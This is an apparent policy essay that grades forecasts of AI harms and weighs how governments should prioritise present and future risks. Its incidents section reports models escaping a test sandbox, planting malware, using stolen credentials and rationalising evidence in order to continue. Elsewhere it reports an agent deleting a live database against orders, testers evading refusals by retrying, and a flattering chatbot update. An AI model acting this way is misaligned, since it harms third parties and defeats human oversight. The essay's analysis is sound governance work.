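According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three incidents, followed by a fourth in August. In all four, the instructions described a simulated hacking exercise with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. They worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details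 from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation, but it changed its mind after replaying parts of the records with altered evidence. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behavior when it was given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuit of their task. In a recreation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

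The configuration mistake is not a complete explanation either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

These incidents were still far from the catastrophe at the end of Amodei's range. In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. The models were also running without the safeguards used in the public versions. A search of about 481 million records found no other incident as severe, but most of the records were not from hacking tests, so they can't be used to calculate a meaningful rate. In September, Anthropic still judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low.

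The error here is mainly in grouping two different harms together. AI systems that act against real targets without permission are a present harm, while permanent loss of control remains a possible future one. An official who had given them a single undated entry would have been watching for the wrong thing. If the entry had been split, as with job loss, the milder harm could have moved to the near-term group in 2026 while the extreme one stayed where it was.

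Amodei had called long-term risks "abstract and distant", which was wrong for the milder ones. He deserves some credit for asking for tests of whether autonomous systems could escape control. He also suggested that policymakers prepare for long-term risks indirectly, by practising on more imminent ones. The incidents are a good reason to take his call for tests more seriously than his suggestion about practice. Practice on other risks would not have revealed the incidents, and Anthropic admits that its own pre-release tests did not warn it of such severe behaviour. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August.

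### Near-term harms that persisted

Several harms that Amodei had classed as short-term were still causing damage three years later. One was propaganda. Ortutay reports that Anthropic described nine influence operations from places including Russia, Iran and Turkey. Some used hundreds of fake accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people.

Privacy had become a larger problem. Anthropic found people using its models to build systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. The espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African authority. That theft was also a cyberattack, a mid-term harm that had made the near-term harm to privacy worse. Anthropic also disrupted fraud, including a network of fake dating apps, though Amodei's list did not mention fraud by name.

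Factual errors persisted at least until mid-2025, and they were one of the obstacles to misuse in biology. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. More accurate models would be better for almost everyone, but they would also remove this obstacle.

### The UK government's forecasts to 2025

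The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, from October 2023, is in some ways easier to grade because it attaches percentages to words such as "unlikely" (25% to 35%) and "almost certain" (95% to 100%). Its deadline is less clear. "To 2025" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, and one passage refers to the next 18 months, which would end in about April 2025.

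| Forecast | Stated likelihood | What happened | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI fully automates hacking by 2025 | Unlikely | People still set the targets in the 2026 operations that Anthropic studied | Right |
| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks previously beyond them | Almost certain | The clearest cases date from 2026 | Right, but possibly late |
| Physical supply chains remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain | Hong and colleagues supplied the materials, and few novices succeeded even so | Probably right, but not tested directly |
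| Criminals are "less likely" to create novel malware | No percentage | Many used AI to write malware, but it is unclear how much was novel | Uncertain |
| Synthetic media "could" make up a large share of online content by 2026 | No percentage | Any outcome would fit | Cannot be graded |

Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, about 67% had used AI to write malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), an article from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This does not contradict the forecast, because much malware is a variation on existing code, but it makes the forecast look too reassuring.

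The score for the claim about less skilled attackers depends heavily on the deadline. Reading "almost certain" as 97.5% gives a Brier score of 0.0006 (nearly perfect) if the attacks came in time, and 0.95 (nearly the worst possible) if they came a few months late. The same forecast about hacking in general would have been useful to a minister in both cases. A score based on a single deadline can therefore be a poor measure of how well a forecast would have guided policy.

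The government's broadest judgment was that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks by 2025 than to create wholly new ones. This has held up well for fraud, propaganda and hacking, but it would have been a poor guide to 2026, when AI systems under test attacked real companies without anyone intending it.

### How much a few forecasts can prove

Neither set of forecasts is much evidence of forecasting skill. Someone guessing at random has a one in eight chance of getting three independent yes-or-no questions right. Amodei's forecasts were not independent, because they all assumed that AI would keep improving quickly. If that assumption was right, several of the forecasts were likely to be right too. Selection is also a problem, because people are more likely to revisit a 2023 forecast if it looks prescient.

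Much of the evidence also comes from Anthropic, which Amodei runs. The company has an interest in his warnings looking accurate. It also has an interest in its models looking safe, which was stronger while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. These interests could bias the evidence in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think the biases cancel out. Outside checks help, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents with access to records and staff.

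It takes nearly 40 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of recognising a forecaster who is right 70% of the time, while keeping the chance of mistaking a guesser for a skilled forecaster to 5%. A ministry that recorded ten such forecasts a year, each with a probability, a deadline and a test, would need about four years to find out whether its forecasters did better than guessing.

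## How technical advances change the harms

Most of the 2023 forecasts depended on AI models becoming more skilled. But harms also change when models get cheaper, gain new tools or reach more people, even if their skills stay the same. If officials know which of these changes would make a harm possible, or much worse, they can watch for them.

### Skill thresholds

Many harmful tasks are chains of steps, and failing at any step means failing at the whole task. One hacking test in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, would complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 98% per step, it would complete about 52%. These figures are only illustrative, because real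 agents can often retry a failed step, but they show how a modest gain in skill at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task.

In 2025, the success rate of leading models at writing working exploits for known software flaws in a single attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30%, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl. When models are bad at a harmful task, their incompetence limits the harm without anyone having to design or pay for a safeguard. That protection can disappear as models improve, even if nobody decides to remove it.

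### Falling costs and open-weight copies

At first, usually only a few companies have a new capability, and they can monitor how customers use it. Once a developer releases a similar open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, it can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but people with the parameters can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

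Several groups estimate how many months open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its estimates since 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, with earlier American models. It found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of a model from December 2025.

| Source | Capability | Lag |
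| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025. Epoch's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range, but the two groups use different tests, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing. Either way, the gap is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. If a legislature started work the day a capability first appeared in a closed model and its law took effect two years later, a gap of four to seven months would mean people had already been able to download the capability for 17 to 20 months.

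Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

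The same copies help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can protect against millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

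### Tools and less supervision

A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent with access to files, payments or a company's servers can do the damage itself. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. A model that could only suggest code could not have done this.

Longer tasks also give agents more chances to make mistakes. Suppose an agent takes a seriously harmful action once in every 10,000 actions (an invented rate). The chance of at least one such action would be about 1% in a task of 100 actions and about 63% in a task of 10,000. Human supervision gets harder too, because an hour of an agent's work can take a person a week to read. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, note that risks now arise from tools and organisational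 processes as well as from a model's answers. Testing the model alone can therefore miss some of these risks.

### Mass adoption

A rare failure happens often when enough people use the system. If a chatbot fails badly in one of every million conversations, a billion conversations a week will produce 1,000 failures a week, or 52,000 a year. A billion is a modest figure, at fewer than 1.5 conversations for each of the 700 million weekly users Bengio and colleagues counted. Before release, testers would need about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

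Better models do not necessarily reduce the total number of failures. If a developer halves the failure rate while use triples, failures rise by half. Wider use also reaches more people for whom a mistake is especially dangerous. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week.

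### Teams of agents

Agents that behave well alone can behave worse together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The software could not meet both goals, because even treating only the necessary 27 of 100 test patients, at $4,000 each, and discharging the rest, at $500 each, would cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

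With Claude Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 test patients who had sepsis. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points for the two least capable models. On another task, which involved a news recommender that could gain views by spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Good teamwork on one task therefore does little to guarantee good teamwork on another.

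Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice harm or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the recommender results less well. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone worked best. The study covered only Claude models and used goals designed to conflict, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other systems. The findings still give testing institutes a good reason to examine teams as well as single models.

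### AI that speeds up AI research

Faster AI research would make all of these changes happen sooner. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI coding agent, had made one component of the software used to train the company's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, but AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini models, so it was helping to speed up the training of the kind of model it runs on.

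How much AI speeds up research overall depends on the work it can't speed up. If AI made half of research work ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. If progress sped up by the same factor, the length of tasks AI can complete would double every 71 days instead of every 129. Over two years it would grow about 1,250-fold instead of 50-fold. This calculation probably overstates the effect, because progress also depends on computing power, which takes longer to build. Even a much smaller speed-up would give governments less warning of every other harm.

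### Sexual images made without consent

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. Until then, convincing video effects had been so expensive that almost no one was at risk of this. The software used a neural network in which one part learned expressions and head positions, and a separate part for each person learned to redraw that person's face. Feeding a performer's expressions into the part trained on an actress put the actress's face on the performer's body. This took hundreds of pictures, a powerful graphics card and many hours, so most victims were celebrities.

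DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, could generate a fake nude from one photograph of a clothed woman, so any woman with a picture on social media could now become a victim. Its creator withdrew the app within days, but this did not stop its use because copies continued to circulate. According to the security company Sensity, users of a similar tool on the messaging service Telegram had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women by the end of July 2020.

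The next change came from open-weight image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022. It could create a new picture from a written description. Users could switch off its filter for explicit images, and they soon found ways to teach it a particular person's appearance from about a dozen photographs. That November, Stability AI released a version trained on data with explicit images removed. The new version was much worse at producing nudes, but many people kept using the old one.

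Cheap "nudifier" apps, which the EU later banned, brought the practice into schools. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, some as young as 11, learned that boys they knew had used such an app to make fake nudes of them. The offenders needed no technical skill, and many were too young for criminal law to deter them much.

By the end of December 2025, people could make sexualised images of someone without a separate app. On the social network X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph and tell the built-in chatbot, Grok, to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly under her picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate did not separate altered photographs of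 real people from images of invented ones. Platforms had mostly relied on removing harmful images after users uploaded them, but X's own chatbot was making and publishing these images. X limited the feature to paying users, and in mid-January said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing.

Technology has also helped victims. StopNCII, a service launched in 2021, lets people create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device. Participating sites can then block copies without receiving the picture. This limits repeated sharing, but the fingerprint can't match a newly generated image. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on how common and severe the harm is remain limited, so it is uncertain how much the harm has grown overall.

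### Emotional dependence on chatbots

People were already forming attachments to much simpler chatbots. Replika, a companion app that opened to the public in 2017, relied heavily on scripted replies at first and later used language models that could respond to almost anything. Lonely adults who sought out a companion were most obviously at risk. When the company removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users grieved, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. A company can normally limit the harm from a product by withdrawing a feature, but here the withdrawal itself caused distress.

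Character.AI, which launched publicly in September 2022, let users create and talk to any character they liked, and it became popular with teenagers. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its characters, and his mother later sued. Each conversation carried a notice that the characters were not real, and users stated their own age. Neither measure did much to protect a child who was attached to a character despite knowing it was software. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

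General-purpose assistants then gained the features of companions. In May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, which could speak with emotional expression and reply about as quickly as a person. ChatGPT had previously started each chat without details from earlier ones, but during 2024 it began to carry saved details about a user into new chats, and in April 2025 it began to draw on all of the user's past conversations. Someone who had opened it for help with homework could now end up confiding in a chatbot that kept a record of their troubles. Longer relationships also exposed a weakness in the models' training, and in August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable during long conversations.

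Ordinary product testing made chatbot flattery worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. The update had done well in trials with users, partly because people like to be agreed with, so measuring user satisfaction can't protect people from this kind of harm.

Evidence on voice is less clear. In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice. At moderate use, people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but the advantage shrank with heavy use. People who used the chatbot more, in any form, tended to be lonelier and more dependent. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

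OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses about emotional reliance by roughly 80%. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and it covers the model's replies rather than users' wellbeing, but it suggests that newer models can be safer as well as more capable. Some users still preferred GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced in August 2025. After they protested, the company brought it back for paying customers until February 2026.

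### How much slow adoption limits the harms

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic and social effects will take decades, even if AI itself progresses rapidly. Researchers first have to invent methods, companies then have to turn them into products, and people and organisations have to adopt those products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. The paper compares AI to electricity, so its argument that the effects will be slow does not imply that they will be small.

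AI appears to spread slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. A review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime, found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. One sepsis-prediction tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, which helps explain why hospitals are cautious. Change also appears slow in office work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

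More recent evidence is mixed. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that almost 49% of US adults used AI chatbots in 2026, up from 33% two years earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, cites a long-running Stanford study's conclusion that AI "is not yet paying its way". We can't infer much about harm from either finding, because a person can become dependent on a chatbot without raising anyone's productivity.

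The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that the boldest users, not the most careful institutions, set the pace of adoption. The group, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, points out that hospitals may still lack a good sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Those doctors did not have to wait for a hospital to buy anything. The group also expects AI companies to use AI to improve AI, which they can do without waiting for slow-moving customers. In 2025 it predicted that this would become a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years.

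Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as regulation and the need for real-world trials. They also thought that AI was nowhere near improving itself. METR's later finding that models' research abilities were improving rapidly weakens the second claim but not the first. They acknowledge that AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which chatbots reinforce delusions, surprised most observers. They take this as a reason to build institutions that can respond to unexpected harms instead of relying on predictions.

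Their claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, looks weaker after the incidents of 2026, in which models broke into real companies' systems during tests. They could reply that connecting a model to the internet counts as deployment, but a government that waited for a product launch would still have acted too late to prevent the break-ins.

The two histories suggest that both sides are right, but about different harms. Fake nudes spread quickly because one user was enough to harm a victim, and dependence grew through an app that people had already installed. Neither harm required an employer or hospital to change how it worked. Officials should expect harms like these soon after the technology becomes capable of causing them. When an institution has to reorganise its work first, the harm may come years later, and officials can use that time to write rules.

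## Setting priorities between present and future harms

Officials who know which harms could arrive soon still have to divide money and staff among them, and legislators have to divide their time. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have argued about whether warnings of catastrophe distort these choices.

### The dispute over distraction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that leading AI scientists and company heads had signed. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI ethics specialists objected, and *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of their replies. Ryan Calo wanted people to focus on privacy, bias and environmental effects, because those harms are already happening. Mark Riedl pointed out that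 research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson called the statement "regulatory interference", suggesting that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the EU's coming AI Act.

Critics still often complain that fear of an AI catastrophe distracts from other harms. *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026), for example, warns that people who blindly believe AI could kill us will miss real risks, such as economic and social upheaval.

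The case for early work on catastrophe rests on how much there is to lose. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a Nature editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", appeals to the basic risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would kill a million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the next decade. That is 1,000 deaths on average, which is too many to ignore.

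However, a government can use the rule only to decide whether to look into the risk, not how much to spend on it. Suppose £10 million could either pay for safeguards against this disaster or prevent 50 deaths from a present harm. The safeguards are the better choice only if they remove more than 5% of the risk. For most AI catastrophes, nobody can estimate well how much of the risk safeguards would remove, so people who agree about the danger can still reasonably disagree about the budget.

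Others think we don't have to choose between present and future harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that we should generally doubt claims that one worry about AI crowds out another. If present harms make catastrophes more likely, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue, reducing them can also help prevent catastrophes. This is a good reason for the two camps to stop treating each other as opponents. But some trade-offs remain, since a testing institute with one vacancy can't hire both a biologist and an expert on discrimination.

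### What the survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance.

| Experiment | Date | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
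| Study 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| Study 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. The first group's were about existential risks, the second's about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

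The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in Studies 1 and 3. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

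One result did point towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, enough to produce three or four false positives at the usual 5% significance level. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance. In the larger Study 3, the rating rose by 0.11 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points in that experiment is unlikely.

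This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that reading about extinction makes a person stop caring about bias or job losses. But the participants saw only five headlines, so their answers can't show the effect of years of coverage. Many of them, including those in the control group, had probably seen similar stories before, which could make the measured effect smaller.

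The larger limitation is that the main results come from respondents rating each kind of harm separately. A respondent can give both nine out of ten, but a committee with 20 hours for hearings can't spend all 20 on each. A public survey also doesn't measure how lobbyists, advisers and companies influence ministers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

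Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

### Evidence from governments and funders

The distraction argument also depends on several claims about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions them in turn. One version of the argument holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The order may be the reverse, with ChatGPT attracting the investment and the investment making people more worried about extinction. Even if the talk did increase the hype, that would not necessarily reduce work on present harms. The paper takes more seriously the worry that technology executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract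 from those harms.

Government actions in 2023 give some support to both sides. At the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to catastrophe. Kurbalija complained in *How can we deal with AI risks?* that the summit's declaration mentioned short-term risks only in passing and medium-term ones not at all. But a few days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order that covered fraud, bias, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous capabilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it is better evidence of what the US government was paying attention to in 2023 than of lasting protection.

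Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. Where these documents discussed safety, they dealt overwhelmingly with near-term concerns such as disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity. They rarely mentioned the concentration of power or the risks of much more capable systems. Economic development competed with these near-term concerns for attention far more than extinction did. Official statements do not show how governments spend their money, but these give little support to the idea that talk of catastrophe dominates AI policy everywhere.

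Funding is harder to interpret because total spending on AI is growing. Suppose a funder doubles its AI budget from £10 million to £20 million and cuts the share for present harms from 80% to 50%. Spending on present harms rises from £8 million to £10 million, so one side can correctly say that nothing has been lost, and the other that most of the new money went elsewhere. To show that warnings of catastrophe diverted money from present harms, a researcher would have to estimate what the funder would have spent without those warnings.

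Campaigners have their own reason not to rely on warnings about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), whose organisations want more public engagement with AI policy, report that messages about existential risk have not led to sustained action, and that people became more concerned when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, the public probably gives less attention to extinction than critics fear.

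### Assessing a risk and the politics of risk

Sætra and Danaher think the two camps are often answering different questions. Some assess how likely a particular risk is and how much damage it would do. Others ask about the politics of risk: who gains when a society concentrates on one danger, whose problems it neglects, and which futures it starts to treat as acceptable.

Sætra and Danaher recommend assessing harms through ordinary risk management, which places each harm in a matrix by likelihood and impact. In their tentative example, human extinction from runaway AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a lower impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. It could acknowledge the risk of extinction but decide to tolerate it for now. They compare this to a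 chemical company, where competent managers would plan both to prevent spills this year and to prepare for a future in which the whole business model may no longer work.

Bryson's accusation concerns the purpose of the 2023 statement and the effect it would have on legislation, so it does not fit in such a matrix. Selfish motives among the signatories would not make extinction any less likely, and companies could use even a real danger to weaken the AI Act. An official needs test results and forecasts to assess the danger, and lobbying records and proposed amendments to assess Bryson's accusation.

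The distinction clarifies the argument but will not always settle it. Some critics consider putting numbers on risks a political act. Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics with this view would agree to help fill in a risk matrix, but suggest that the two sides could still form a tactical alliance to pass rules that cover both sets of risks.

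### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had already made the case for such alliances in 2021. Their paper *Bridging the Gap* borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. Stix and Maas give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what this can achieve. The method suits cases where a shared practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon.

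They suggest military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others could misuse as areas for agreement. For instance, two people could support the same limits on publishing, one because criminals could use the research now and the other because of what much more advanced AI could do later.

Some measures, such as outside audits, address harms on several time horizons. A law could give independent auditors access to an AI system and its records. The auditors could then check whether the system rejects job applicants unfairly, whether it would help with a biological attack, and whether it takes actions nobody authorised. The same legal power would cover all three checks, although each needs its own tests and specialists.

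US law now requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps people suffering a present harm but does almost nothing to prevent people from losing control of AI. Tests of whether a model would resist being shut down address that risk, but they don't help a pupil whose classmates have made fake nudes of her. Stix and Maas accept that some projects matter to only one group. Because a search for common ground would leave these projects out, governments have to fund them on their own merits or combine several in one bill.

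Stix and Maas argue that experts have more influence when they are united. They contrast a damaging public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003 with the work of scientists who helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Three cases are weak evidence for a general rule, particularly because Stix and Maas chose them to illustrate it.

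An agreement between people focused on present AI harms and people focused on future ones can break down when circumstances change, because nobody worked out its limits in advance. It can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result is an agreement so vague that it commits nobody to anything, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". A certification scheme that names the required tests is much more useful. The parties to an audit law should therefore settle which tests come first before they announce that they agree.

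### Sorting by urgency and consequence

A government also needs a way to match harms to responses, and Qiao and colleagues offer one in their November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference. The writing group came from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference itself. One of the three co-leads was from the University of Cambridge, and the contributors included Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. The report also assesses how well prepared 24 countries are, but it does not cover military AI.

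Their scheme uses two measures. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how little time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Together they lead to four kinds of response:

| | Limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
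| **More urgent** | Rapid response: reporting, warnings, removal and remedies | Safeguards before deployment: dangerous-capability tests, limits on use, and ways to take over or shut down |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management: quality checks, human review and user feedback | Long-term monitoring: tracking effects and adjusting training, teaching and job support |

A single fake nude would need a rapid response because it spreads quickly, though it directly affects few people. Gradual job loss would need long-term monitoring. The risk of AI helping with a biological attack would require safeguards before deployment, since there would be little time to stop an attack and no way to undo the deaths. Minor errors by a chatbot that gives library opening hours would need only routine management.

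The scheme's main advantage over sorting by date is that it can classify a harm as urgent before it happens. A biological attack may be years away, but the time to add safeguards is before a developer releases the model. Officials who classify harms only as "near-term" or "long-term" could easily miss this. Qiao and colleagues also expect harms to move between categories as AI spreads and safeguards improve, so they recommend regular reviews.

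But unlike Sætra and Danaher's matrix, the scheme does not measure likelihood, so a well-documented danger and a speculative one could end up in the same box. Qiao and colleagues discuss the strength of the evidence separately, so officials still need to record each harm's certainty, one of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, as well as its box.

The scheme also has no numerical thresholds. Biased hiring software, for example, could belong under routine management if officials look at each rejection, or under long-term monitoring if they look at the total. The scheme helps officials choose a type of response, but to divide a budget among the boxes, they still have to estimate what each measure would achieve for its cost.

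### The narrowed scope of the 2026 safety report

The *International AI Safety Report* provides an example of a choice between harms. The 2025 edition (Bengio, 2025) had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped all four as separate topics in the 2026 edition, which concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They also dropped the sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and added one on human autonomy.

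Bengio and colleagues said they narrowed the report because careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. They did not claim that the dropped harms had become less serious.

The 2026 edition still covers harms that people suffer today from scams, fraud, nonconsensual sexual images and unreliable systems, so the change was not simply a move from present harms to future ones. The new boundary depends on whether a risk comes from the most advanced capabilities. It is somewhat arbitrary, because frontier models also use a great deal of electricity and can be biased.

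The division of labour works only if others address the harms that one body leaves out. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July 2026, includes environmental implications and human rights in its table of contents. Bias and privacy could come under human rights, but copyright has no obvious place. The panel said it had focused on some of the most pressing risks and was not trying to cover every one. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

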